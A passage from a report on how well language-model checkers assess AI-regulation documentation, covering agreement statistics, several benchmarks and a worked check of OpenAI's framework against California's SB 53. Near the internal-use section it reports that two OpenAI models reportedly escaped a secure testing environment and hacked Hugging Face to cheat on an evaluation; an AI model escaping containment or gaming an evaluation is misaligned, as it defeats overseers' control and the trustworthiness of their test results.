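Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of items to which the expert gave grade i and the model gave grade j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance if the model gave out the same number of each grade at random. The weight wᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the grades, so a two-grade mistake counts four times as much as a one-grade mistake.

Suppose an expert grades ten checklist items as missing (1), vague (2) or adequate (3), and finds two missing, three vague and five adequate. A checker agrees on the missing and adequate items but grades all three vague items as adequate. Each of these three mistakes is off by one grade, so the average squared distance from the expert's grades is 3/10, or 0.3. If the checker's two 1s and eight 3s were assigned to the items at random, the expected average would be 1.34. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.3/1.34 = 0.78.

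| Checker's mistakes | Items correct | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls all three vague items adequate | 7 of 10 | 0.78 |
| Calls both missing items adequate | 8 of 10 | 0.18 |

A checker that never recognises vagueness can thus score a weighted kappa of 0.78, because vague is only one step from adequate. Weighted kappa suits scales where small differences matter little. In documentation checks, the dispute is often over whether a disclosure is vague or adequate, so a high weighted kappa is weak evidence that a checker distinguishes the two well.

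### Disagreement among the experts

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to more than two raters. For the experts in *AIReg-Bench* it was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues describe as moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Two annotators caused much of the disagreement. On average, one scored 0.917 points low and the other 0.600 points high. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept both annotators' scores, since dropping raters after seeing the results would have made the data look more reliable than they were.

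The experts disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answered 1 would be four points off despite agreeing with one expert.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.863 measures its agreement with the median of three expert scores, and the experts' alpha of 0.651 measures their agreement with each other. The higher kappa therefore doesn't show that the model grades better than the experts. The median removes much of the inconsistency of individual raters, so it is easier to match than any one expert's score.

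A fairer method is to compare how closely the model and one expert each agree with the remaining experts. Marino and colleagues ran this kind of test on 60 items with three annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none. This is the best evidence in the study that a 2025 model could replace one member of such a panel.

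The kappa still measures agreement with a particular panel. No court had interpreted the articles, and the technical standards that would clarify them were unfinished. A vendor would be wrong to advertise its checker as "86% accurate" based on a kappa of 0.86, because kappa is not a percentage of correct answers and the panel may have misread the law.

### Lenient and harsh grading

The weakest model in the main comparison, OpenAI's o3 mini, gave a higher score than the median expert on 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower score on only 1.7%. GPT-4o also tended to score higher than the experts, even though the models had instructions to ignore any self-assessment in the documentation and to be "rigorous but fair". But five of the ten models, including the two with the highest kappas, scored slightly lower than the experts on average.

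Marino and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4o's scoring by telling it to be critical and "harsh but fair". Its average scores moved closer to the experts', but its weighted kappa, rank correlation and average error all got worse. Lowering every score by the same amount would have kept the excerpts in the same order, so the drop in rank correlation suggests that the model marked down some of the wrong excerpts.

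Moving the pass mark may work better. GPT-4o ranked the excerpts almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.842 against 0.856), and its main fault was that its scores were too high. If a checker gives adequate answers a 5 and vague ones a 4, its user can treat a 4 as vague. This doesn't change the ranking, but someone first has to set the pass mark using expert labels, and check it again whenever the model changes.

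GPT-4o's scores agreed with Grok 3 mini's at a kappa of 0.92 and with o3 mini's at 0.87. All three were lenient, so a majority vote among them would probably be lenient too.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark tests whether a system complies, not whether its documentation discloses what it should. One published excerpt describes a traffic monitor whose training data came mostly from affluent city districts. Outlying areas had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports. The excerpt discloses this, along with the developer's incomplete attempts to correct it. The experts scored the system's compliance with Article 10 at 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 3. A documentation check could reasonably mark the disclosure of bias as adequate, even though the system may break the law.

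In their prompt for generating the excerpts, Marino and colleagues also barred violations that were really faults in the documentation, such as "lies or missing details", and asked for detailed, substantive prose. A model could therefore do well on this benchmark without being able to tell a missing disclosure from a vague one.

The experts still commented on detail. One complained that the traffic monitor's documentation mentioned methods for reducing bias but not their effect, and cited this as one reason for a middling compliance score. Another wanted slightly more detail on the data's assumptions and preparation, but took this into account in the realism score. A third found it suspicious that the excerpt gave figures for the bias but none for the mitigation, and also lowered the realism score. Missing detail could affect either score because vagueness had no separate grade.

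An appendix listing recurring themes in the experts' comments contains little about vague wording. For data governance, record keeping and human oversight, the themes are mainly faults in the systems, such as gaps in the data, unlogged decision steps and missing stop buttons. The themes for risk management and robustness are closer to vague wording, because they concern documentation that fails to demonstrate or describe continuous measures. However, the list doesn't distinguish missing descriptions from overly thin ones, and it gives no counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than the experts, wrote the list by summarizing the pooled comments.

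Several other features limit what the scores show about frontier documentation:

- Each excerpt covers a single article, so the model never has to search a long document or follow a reference to another one.
- GPT-4.1 mini's idea of realistic documentation may differ from what a developer's lawyers would approve.
- The articles set requirements for high-risk systems, and mostly don't resemble the lists of facts in Annex XI or the ten framework elements in SB 53.
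- The models are several generations old.

Marino and colleagues suggest extending the benchmark to general-purpose models and real filings. Testing current models on the existing excerpts would be easier, since the data and code are public. They would probably score higher, but if models already match the median about as often as a good expert does, much of any further gain would come from imitating this panel more closely.

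Later work on the AI Act mostly examines related tasks. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports on a competition to answer questions about the Act, with a baseline that gives GPT-5.5 five passages from the law. One sample question is whether the documentation of a high-risk system has to specify the required hardware. An automated checker needs this information, but it also has to assess what the developer wrote.

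*Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act into 43 machine-checkable criteria. On two systems, it reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labour. The paper acknowledges that its results depend on its own reading of those articles, and with only two systems, chance could explain much of the agreement.

Cappelli (2026), in *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts*, tested a checker on cases such as algorithmic hiring and facial recognition in shops. The experts found it useful before an audit, but it was weaker on highly technical questions and questions involving several laws. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that many existing tools help to classify a system's risk but do not help once compliance depends on evidence, which is roughly where a documentation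 check begins.

### Short model cards and two laws

Yang and colleagues compared PASTA, their tool for checking one description of an AI system against several laws, with three practising lawyers. They paired each of 18 sections from three model cards with 18 articles, ten from the AI Act and eight from California's privacy law. The lawyers and the tool, which used Claude Sonnet 4, scored each of the 324 pairs from 0 to 5 on how relevant the section was to the article and on how seriously it departed from the requirement. The lawyers took nearly nine hours each on average.

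| | Relevance | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation with the lawyers' median | 0.761 | 0.626 |
| Average size of error, in points | 0.542 | 0.284 |
| Scores within one point of the lawyers' | 87.4% | 94.1% |

On violations, the tool's scores were fewer points away from the lawyers' scores, but it was worse at ranking the pairs. This can happen when most pairs involve little or no violation, because scores of zero then match easily and the ranking depends on the few serious cases. The 94.1% would be easier to interpret alongside the result for a program that always answered zero.

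PASTA also tended to score serious cases lower than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues call this "conservative" because the tool avoids reporting violations on uncertain evidence. A regulator would more likely call it lenient, because serious cases most need attention.

The choice of sections further limits the comparison. Yang and colleagues picked the six sections of each card that PASTA had given the highest average violation scores. This gave the lawyers more to assess, but it excluded the sections with lower scores, so the study can't show how many problems PASTA misses there. The sections are also very short, since the template recommends 40 to 60 words for describing a data set. And the scoring guide assigns "vague or incomplete" text to a single level, so good agreement wouldn't show that PASTA can distinguish vague text from incomplete text.

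The lawyers agreed moderately with one another. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency between raters, was 0.594 for violations, and it rose to 0.625 when Yang and colleagues added PASTA as a fourth rater. This suggests that PASTA's scores broadly follow the lawyers', but some versions of the statistic rise whenever a rater who broadly agrees with the others is added.

In a separate study, 12 people who build AI systems used PASTA on their own projects. On average, they took 28 minutes to fill in a card and 6.5 minutes to review the report. They rated their confidence at 4.73 out of 5 for spotting problems under particular laws and 3.91 for finding ways to fix them. Five of the seven who had described themselves as fairly familiar with AI rules had overlooked major obligations that the tool pointed out.

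These results show that people found the reports usable, and perhaps educational, but not that the reports were right, because a clear explanation can give people confidence in a wrong verdict. One participant said that if PASTA flagged something, they might delete it from their documentation. A checker that penalises described problems more than silence would encourage this. Checking against a fixed list of required disclosures reduces the incentive, because the checker would count a deleted answer as missing.

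### Drafts with known gaps

The study closest to detecting missing disclosures is *Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned a pre-final version of Annex IV, the AI Act's documentation list for high-risk systems, and three related articles into 65 questions. They drafted documentation for a credit-approval system and a system that predicts medical expenses, using material IBM had published about similar open-source programs. Where that material lacked something the Act requires, such as a risk management system, they deliberately left a gap. They tracked which questions each draft answered, so they knew which answers were missing.

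They tested three set-ups. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from June 2023, read the draft and scored each answer from 1 to 5. DoXpert, a retrieval tool, instead searched for the paragraphs closest to each question and had GPT-4 answer from those paragraphs alone. Sovrano and colleagues report precision and recall for answers that are present. Converting these to counts of missing answers, over both drafts, gives a different picture:

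| Set-up | Missing answers caught | Present answers wrongly reported missing | Share of "missing" verdicts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoXpert | 48 of 67 | 4 of 63 | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 58 of 67 | 30 of 63 | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 of 67 | 0 of 63 | 1 of 1 |

Sovrano and colleagues conclude that DoXpert was better at identifying gaps. It was more accurate overall, scoring 81.5% and 83.1% on the two drafts, compared with 69.2% and 70.8% for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 caught more of the gaps, but also wrongly reported almost half of the answers that were present as missing. The better choice depends on whether a person will review the flagged items.

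GPT-3.5 accepted almost everything. In one case it wrote that the installation instructions were "not explicitly mentioned" but still judged the question well answered. DoXpert's mistakes were subtler. For example, it treated general fairness statistics as evidence that the document gave the system's accuracy for specific groups of people. Current models probably make far fewer mistakes of the first kind, but the second kind resembles accepting vague text because it is close to the subject of the question.

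This test doesn't measure vagueness either. Sovrano and colleagues counted an answer as present if any text contributed to it, even partly, because deciding how much detail the law requires would have taken a lawyer.

Three legal experts reviewed the credit and medical documents after gaps found with DoXpert had been filled and the tool had been run again. A majority of the experts accepted 61 of the 65 answers in the credit document and 53 of the 65 in the medical one. DoXpert agreed with the majority on 63 answers (96.9%) and 55 answers (84.6%), respectively. A program that accepted every answer would have agreed on 61 and 53, only two fewer in each document.

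By majority, the experts rejected 16 answers across the two documents, and DoXpert caught 5 of them. GPT-4 caught 10, but it also rejected 58 of the 114 answers that the experts accepted. The test was harder for DoXpert because Sovrano and colleagues had already used it to repair the documents, so many of the remaining faults were ones it had overlooked.

The experts often disagreed with each other too. Pairs of them gave the same answer 71% to 88% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.15 to 0.46, because two people who both say "yes" to nearly everything will often agree by chance. Most disagreements were about how much detail was enough. The medical document described the system's developers only as a dedicated team of data scientists. Most experts decided that this didn't clearly identify those responsible, but one decided that it did. They also disagreed about whether a link to outside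 instructions counts as providing instructions.

DoXpert includes a score for how thoroughly a passage explains its subject, which may help predict such disputes. In the combined results, a randomly chosen answer on which all three experts agreed has a higher score than a randomly chosen disputed answer about 63% to 66% of the time, depending on the version of the score. This relationship is too weak to decide whether an answer is adequate, but the score could help choose which answers a second person should read.

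### A test with deleted and blurred passages

A better test would alter published system cards and frontier AI frameworks so that the right verdict is known in advance. Existing human reviews of these documents could help to find suitable passages.

First, experts would choose items that a document answers adequately and mark every passage that supports the answer, including tables, appendices and linked pages. The testers would then make several versions of the document. For SB 53's item on responding to critical safety incidents, they might look like this:

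| Version | Invented text | Right verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | "The safety lead on call can suspend a model within an hour of a confirmed incident. An incident board decides within 24 hours whether to restore access." | Adequate |
| Reworded | "Once we confirm an incident, the safety lead on call has an hour to suspend the model, and an incident board has 24 hours to rule on restoring it." | Adequate |
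| Blurred into boilerplate | "We respond promptly and appropriately to critical safety incidents." | Vague, with a boilerplate note |
| Blurred but specific | "Our incident response team has 12 members in three time zones and trains twice a year." | Vague |
| Deleted | No text on the subject anywhere | Missing |

The reworded version tests whether the checker reacts to signs of editing. The specific but blurred version tests whether irrelevant names and numbers lead it to a wrong verdict. For deletions, the testers must remove every supporting passage, because a sentence left in an appendix could make "missing" the wrong verdict. They must also close the gaps left in the text.

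When a passage is deleted, the correct label is nearly certain, but when it is blurred, the label depends on how much detail the law requires. Experts who haven't seen the original should therefore grade the altered versions independently, using the same written standard as the checker. Cases on which they disagree should go in a separate group. The testers could also remove details one at a time, first the deadlines, then the people responsible, then the power to suspend the model. This would show when the experts' verdict changes from adequate to vague, and whether the checker's verdict changes earlier or later.

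The checker should receive the whole document, with most items unaltered, and its prompt shouldn't mention that anything has changed. If the model memorized the original during training, it might supply the deleted fact anyway. Checking its quotations against the altered document would catch this, and using documents newer than the model would prevent it.

The results should appear as a table of right verdicts against given verdicts, since a single kappa would hide the confusion between vague and adequate. The most useful figures would be:

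- the share of deleted items that the checker reports as missing
- the share of blurred items that it calls adequate, separately for boilerplate and specific text
- the share of original and reworded items that it wrongly flags
- the same shares for experts who see the altered documents under the same conditions

If a checker is right about 90% of the time on one kind of item, measuring its accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 independent cases. Items from the same document aren't fully independent, so 150 or more, from as many developers as possible, would be sensible. If two experts each graded four altered versions of every one of 150 items, and spent 20 minutes on each version, as the annotators in *AIReg-Bench* had for each excerpt, the grading would take 400 hours. At the $50 an hour that Yang and colleagues paid their lawyers, it would cost $20,000, plus the cost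 of confirming deletions in long documents.

Deliberate blurring may still differ from how companies write when they want to reveal little. Having several experts grade a second set of unaltered documents would show whether the results also hold for them. For Annex XI, outsiders would need developers to volunteer completed documentation. The AI Office could instead alter copies of files it has lawfully obtained and run the test internally, publishing only the error rates.

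## A worked check against SB 53's ten elements

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's safety practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It is public and only 20 pages long, so a person can check it against all ten elements by hand and see where an automated checker would have trouble.

The text of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no version number, so a checker has to identify it by its publication date. The framework refers to California's law as "TFAIA", never as SB 53, and uses "systemic risk" to cover both the EU's use of that term and California's "catastrophic risk". OpenAI explains this usage once, on page 2. A checker that receives only a few later passages could assume "systemic risk" refers only to the EU term and ignore text relevant to the California items.

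### Fifteen items and their verdicts

The verdicts below are this report's own illustrations, not findings on whether OpenAI complies with the law. They depend on how much detail a framework needs, which California has not settled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists this among the choices the state makes at the start of implementation. The table uses a fairly strict standard, under which an answer is adequate if someone who learned what OpenAI had done could usually tell whether it matched the text. The check covers only the framework, not the documents it refers to. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

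| Element | Section | What the framework contains | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Standards and best practice | 1, 3 | Approach "informed by" ISO 42001, a NIST framework and "industry best practices"; ISO 27001 certification for security | Vague, with a boilerplate note |
| 2. Defining thresholds | 2.4 | Three tiers of capability each for cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control | Adequate |
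| 2. Assessing thresholds | 2.3 | Tests with "pre-determined" performance levels, then "a holistic judgment" | Vague |
| 3. Applying mitigations | 2.5 | "Appropriate safety mitigations", tailored to the model's capability | Vague |
| 4. Review before deployment | 2.3, 2.5 | No deployment if the remaining risk is too high; a written justification, informed by an internal advisory group | Adequate |
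| 4. Review before extensive internal use | 2.5 | A model "may be approved for continued development and internal use (where applicable)" | Vague |
| 5. Third parties | 2.3, 5 | "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Vague |
| 6. Revisiting and updating | 7 | An assessment at least every 12 months; named roles that can propose updates; a public changelog | Adequate |
| 6. Criteria for updates | 7.2 | Factors "such as" changes in law, capabilities and industry practice | Vague |
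| 6. Substantial modification | 4 | Lighter evaluations "from time to time", for example when an updated model comes out | Vague, close to missing |
| 7. Security of model weights | 3 | Encryption, multi-party approval, detailed logging, staff screening | Adequate |
| 8. Identifying incidents | 2.6 | Automated monitoring, staff reports, user feedback, notices from regulators or the press | Adequate |
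| 8. Responding to incidents | 2.6 | Teams that investigate and, "if necessary", act to contain the incident | Vague |
| 9. Internal governance | 6, 7.1 | The legal entities responsible; "ongoing legal and compliance reviews"; a pointer to another document | Vague until someone reads that document |
| 10. Internal use | 1, 2.5 | Processes that apply "in some cases internally" | Vague |

Five of the 15 items are rated adequate, ten vague and none missing. If a description of the company's actual practice counted as adequate even with little detail, at least four more would pass: assessing thresholds, third parties, criteria for updates and incident response. A checker could report 5 out of 15 or 9 out of 15 from the same text, depending on how one sentence in its instructions defines "adequate".

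OpenAI doesn't tie any particular mitigation to any tier. Section 2.5 lists classifiers, automated detection and human review as ways to find out whether more measures are needed, but a checker could easily misclassify them as mitigations.

The security section lists "27/7/365 incident response capabilities", presumably a typo for 24/7/365. If a language model corrected the typo when quoting the passage, the quotation would fail a program's exact-match check.

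### Capability thresholds

The tier descriptions are the most specific part of the framework. In the CBRN table, a Tier 2 model gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, enough to create known biological or chemical threats. A Tier 3 model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment without human intervention. The item on defining thresholds gets an adequate verdict because these descriptions are specific enough to exclude some models from the higher tiers. For example, a model that only summarises scientific literature is plainly in Tier 1.

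Careful readers could still disagree about whether OpenAI's tiers satisfy SB 53. The law requires a developer to give the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and OpenAI never states which of its tiers is that threshold. It is very unlikely to be Tier 1, which for CBRN means little more help than a search engine provides, or minor help to experts. One reader would accept the tiers as they are, because the statute allows "multiple-tiered thresholds", while another would want to know whether the threshold is Tier 2 or Tier 3.

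OpenAI does worse on the item about assessing thresholds because it names no test and no score. It calls its cyber thresholds "measurable" and says the CBRN tiers quantify capabilities, but neither table contains a measurement. A model that accepts these words as evidence of measurement would grade the item too generously. A keyword search for "threshold" would find the cyber table through its introduction but could miss the CBRN and loss-of-control tables, where OpenAI refers only to tiers.

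A checker that rewarded numbers would make a different mistake. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December 2025, sets two numerical conditions for deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the results could check these conditions. But the first measures how often a model answers restricted questions, not what it can do, so a very capable model behind a good filter would pass. The framework also names four tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, including 40 professional-level hacking challenges, but gives no pass mark for any of them. OpenAI's unnumbered tiers fit the statute's focus on capabilities better, though xAI's figures are easier to verify.

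OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation and describes its approach to it as exploratory. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention influence operations or election interference, so a checker that reports a missing threshold under SB 53 may be wrong. The gap is relevant to the EU's Code of Practice, which the same document also addresses.

OpenAI's description of severe harm includes "greater than 50 fatalities", whereas SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. A stricter reader might also object to this difference, but it is probably loose wording, since the sentence only gives examples and the introduction adopts the statute's own definition.

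### Third-party assessment

This verdict depends on the word "may". OpenAI writes that it may seek input from outside experts, and that this may include independent evaluators or stress tests of safeguards for models approaching a new tier. OpenAI could have outsiders test every model in a given year, or none, and still be consistent with that text.

Section 2.3 is somewhat firmer. When OpenAI analyses whether a model has reached a threshold, it also considers evidence "such as" expert red-teaming and third-party evaluations. A reader could argue from the two passages that OpenAI has described its approach, which is to bring in outsiders case by case, mainly when a model is near a threshold. SB 53 doesn't require third-party testing, so an honest statement that the company uses its discretion might be all the law requires. The argument for "vague" is that readers can't predict from the framework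 how OpenAI will use that discretion.

A keyword search for third-party assessment would return several passages that don't establish whether the framework meets the requirement. The security section mentions independent assessments, external penetration testing and audits, but these test the company's security controls, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They would meet it only if protecting model weights counts as a mitigation of catastrophic risk, which is arguable.

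A checker can't rely on headings either. xAI's framework has a section called "Public transparency and third-party review", whose four numbered points cover adherence to the framework, benchmark results, the company's internal use of AI, and a staff survey. The section mentions third parties only in its introduction, where xAI writes that it may give unredacted documents to outside testers or government agencies. The framework's most concrete statement about third-party review, elsewhere in the document, is that independent assessments found xAI's current models less capable at cyberattacks than a human professional. That result applies to particular models and doesn't establish that xAI will commission such assessments again.

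### Substantial modification

The phrase "substantially modified" doesn't appear in OpenAI's framework. A keyword search for "substantially" finds a warning that the tier for harmful manipulation "may be substantially changed over time", which refers to the policy, not a model. A search for "modify" finds the definition of loss of control.

The key word, "materially", appears in section 4, on model reporting. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example because the model's capabilities "materially change through further post-training", meaning training after the main run. But OpenAI limits this rule to models that are subject to the EU AI Act. If a checker matched the rule to the California item because both cover the same subject, the match would be wrong, since the rule was written for the EU law.

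A later paragraph has no such limit. OpenAI may "from time to time" run lighter evaluations, such as when it releases an updated model, to decide whether the report needs an update. Since section 4 equates this report with SB 53's transparency report, the paragraph arguably addresses the item. But it gives no criterion for a material change, and "may from time to time" commits OpenAI to very little.

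The firmest commitment in the section is to consider an update for the most capable models every six months. A company that relied only on this review could deploy a substantially modified model months before the next review, although SB 53 would require a new report by the time of deployment.

One reader would mark this item missing, because deciding whether to refresh a report differs from deciding whether a modified model needs new disclosures. Another would mark it vague, because the two decisions overlap and OpenAI describes part of the process. "Vague" is the more cautious verdict, and the checker's explanation should name the missing criterion.

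xAI's framework is an easier case. Its closest passage promises to update the framework itself "before major new capabilities are launched", and nothing in the document covers when a modified model requires a new report. A full reading supports "missing" for that version.

### Risk from internal use

OpenAI's processes cover models released outside the company and, "in some cases", models used inside it, but for internal use they cover only "risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". That last phrase nearly repeats the tenth element of SB 53, so almost any search would rank OpenAI's sentence first, and a lenient grader might accept it as sufficient. However, OpenAI doesn't specify which cases "in some cases" includes, so the extent of its internal coverage is unclear.

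The sentence is also narrower than the law. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general and mentions circumventing oversight as one example. Another would be an employee using an unreleased model to help make a biological weapon.

The "in some cases" sentence sets the scope of OpenAI's risk processes as a whole, so the text seems to better support a strict reading, in which they cover internal use only in those unspecified cases. A more generous reader could find an adequate account in other parts of the framework. OpenAI may approve a model for internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable, the loss-of-control tiers describe models that evade monitoring, and OpenAI runs models in restricted environments by default.

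xAI has a different gap. Its framework has one sentence on the subject, which promises a review of catastrophic risks such as "oversight evasion" before extensive internal rollout. That gives the timing but not the method. A keyword search could instead return the point headed "Internal AI usage", which is about measuring how much of xAI's code its models write.

AGORA's copy of SB 53 does not define internal use, so readers could disagree about whether a test run counts. Events in 2026 showed why this matters. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of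 new models while companies train and evaluate them.

### The same sentence in two frameworks

Read alone, OpenAI's answer on standards looks specific, since it names two standards and an organisation. It looks less so beside xAI's.

| | OpenAI | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National standard | AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute | The same |
| International standard | ISO 42001, on managing AI | The same |
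| Industry practice | METR's proposal for "Responsible Scaling Policies"; "industry best practices" | Practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, such as red-teaming protocols |
| What the company does with them | Its approach is "informed by" the standards and "draws on" industry practice | Evaluates them in annual reviews and integrates them into benchmarks and safeguards |

Either company could publish the other's list of standards, and the list would still be true. Neither explains how a standard changed what it does, apart from a brief remark by xAI about aligning one benchmark with "biosecurity consensus". A checker that looked for proper names would pass both answers, and one that read only one framework would have no basis for flagging its answer as boilerplate.

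SB 53 requires every large developer to address the same three kinds of source, and these are prominent examples, so the resemblance isn't evidence of copying or bad faith.

The overall verdict on this element is close because OpenAI, in its security section, reports ISO 27001 certification. An outsider could ask to see that certification, and many companies could not truthfully claim it. A reader who thinks one well-documented standard is enough would mark the element adequate. The table lists it as "vague" because the certification concerns information security and doesn't show how any standard shapes the assessment of catastrophic risk.

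### Why developers keep a voluntary policy as well

OpenAI and Anthropic each maintain an older safety policy alongside the document they wrote for the law. OpenAI's older policy, the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025), overlaps with its newer document but uses different categories and grades.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | April 2025 | May 2026 |
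| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks | Legal requirements in California and the EU |
| Risk categories | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | CBRN; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Grades | Levels such as "High" and "Critical" | Tiers 1 to 3, with none for manipulation |
| Models covered | Does not depend on legal compute thresholds | Models that the two laws cover |

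The companies' main explanation is that a voluntary policy can go further than the law or in a different direction. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as its document for SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains its statement of what best practice should be.

The two kinds of document can use the same words differently. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, "catastrophic risk" refers to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". According to a footnote, the policy doesn't adopt any statutory definition, and Anthropic handles SB 53's thresholds in separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold but could fall well short of the policy's. A checker that matched the two texts on the phrase "catastrophic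 risk" would miss the difference.

A separate policy is also easier to revise, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publicly justify any material change to its statutory framework. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

The companies probably also have a legal motive, although neither announcement mentions one. A large developer can be fined for failing to follow its statutory framework, so it has reason to put ambitious or experimental goals elsewhere. Anthropic's policy, for example, calls the goals in its safety roadmaps "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Critics could fairly worry that developers will keep the binding document vague and put the detail in the voluntary one.

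The separation between OpenAI's statutory and voluntary frameworks may not fully hold. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its contents, not its title, so the Attorney General could argue that a detailed voluntary policy is part of the company's framework. OpenAI strengthens that argument by writing that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and by referring readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for governance details. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also applies outside the statutory document.

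### What happens when a checker reads the wrong document

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra since publishing the Frontier Governance Framework, but that none of their system cards assigned a tier. OpenAI instead graded GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cybersecurity.

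Suppose one checker compares Astra's system card with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy. It finds matching categories and levels, and marks the risk assessments adequate. A second checker uses the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's statutory framework, and finds no loss-of-control tier in the card. Both read their documents correctly, but SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments conducted under the statutory framework, so the first checker used the wrong framework. OpenAI's loss-of-control category does include AI self-improvement, which the Preparedness Framework also covers, but a self-improvement rating can't stand in for a loss-of-control rating.

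OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the law. Both sides can cite the text. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", but it also says that it reviews the tiers for each risk category before accepting the remaining risk. It describes the transparency report and the system card as separate places for results, so a checker that has only the card should look for the report before marking anything as missing.

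A checker needs the company's own document because news coverage can misdescribe it. Forlini's article describes tiers in all four risk categories and different mitigations for each tier, but OpenAI's framework has no tiers for manipulation and no list of mitigations by tier. A checker that took its items from the article would therefore report gaps in promises that OpenAI never made.

Dates can mislead in the same way. In February 2026, before the Frontier Governance Framework existed, the Midas Project made a similar accusation about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, based on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's system card treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project thought this rating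 triggered extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

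Checking GPT-5.3-Codex against the May framework would apply rules that OpenAI published after the model's release. For each model, a checker therefore needs the framework that was in force on the release date and that the developer has identified as its SB 53 framework. It also needs any document that the framework refers to for required content. If that document is a voluntary policy, the report should name it and leave a lawyer to decide whether the reference makes it part of the statutory framework.

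## What reviews of real frontier documents have found

The check of OpenAI's framework covered one document and gave 15 verdicts. Researchers have graded many more documents by hand, and their scores show which disclosures developers usually leave out and which they make only vaguely. The scores could also serve as reference labels for testing a checker, though they were made for other purposes.

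The largest reviews differ in what they grade. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael et al., 2026) is a benchmark meant to help German public bodies choose language models. Its transparency matrix scores what developers disclose, using questions from the EU's Model Documentation Form. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) compares companies on a much broader list of disclosures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) grades the documents in which twelve companies explain how they manage catastrophic risk.

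| | Dalerci and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Websites, model cards and technical papers for 39 models | Public documents of 13 companies, and reports that 7 of them wrote for the index | Safety frameworks of 12 companies |
| Questions | 21 | 100 | 65 |
| Scale | 0 (nothing), 1 (partial), 2 (clear and verifiable) | One point or none | 0% to 100%, in seven steps |
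| Graders | Two people, independently | Two people, independently, then discussion | One researcher per criterion, then two reviewers |
| Part played by a language model | Gave its own scores as a cross-check | Searched for evidence on six companies | None described |
| Typical score | Mean 64% | Mean 41% | Median 18% |

The typical scores of 18% and 64% aren't comparable, because the 18% comes from grading companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, while the 64% comes partly from easy questions, such as whether a model has a version name.

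None of the reviews covers today's leading models. The MÖVE matrix includes GPT-4o and many small open models. Wan and colleagues reviewed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

### How language models took part

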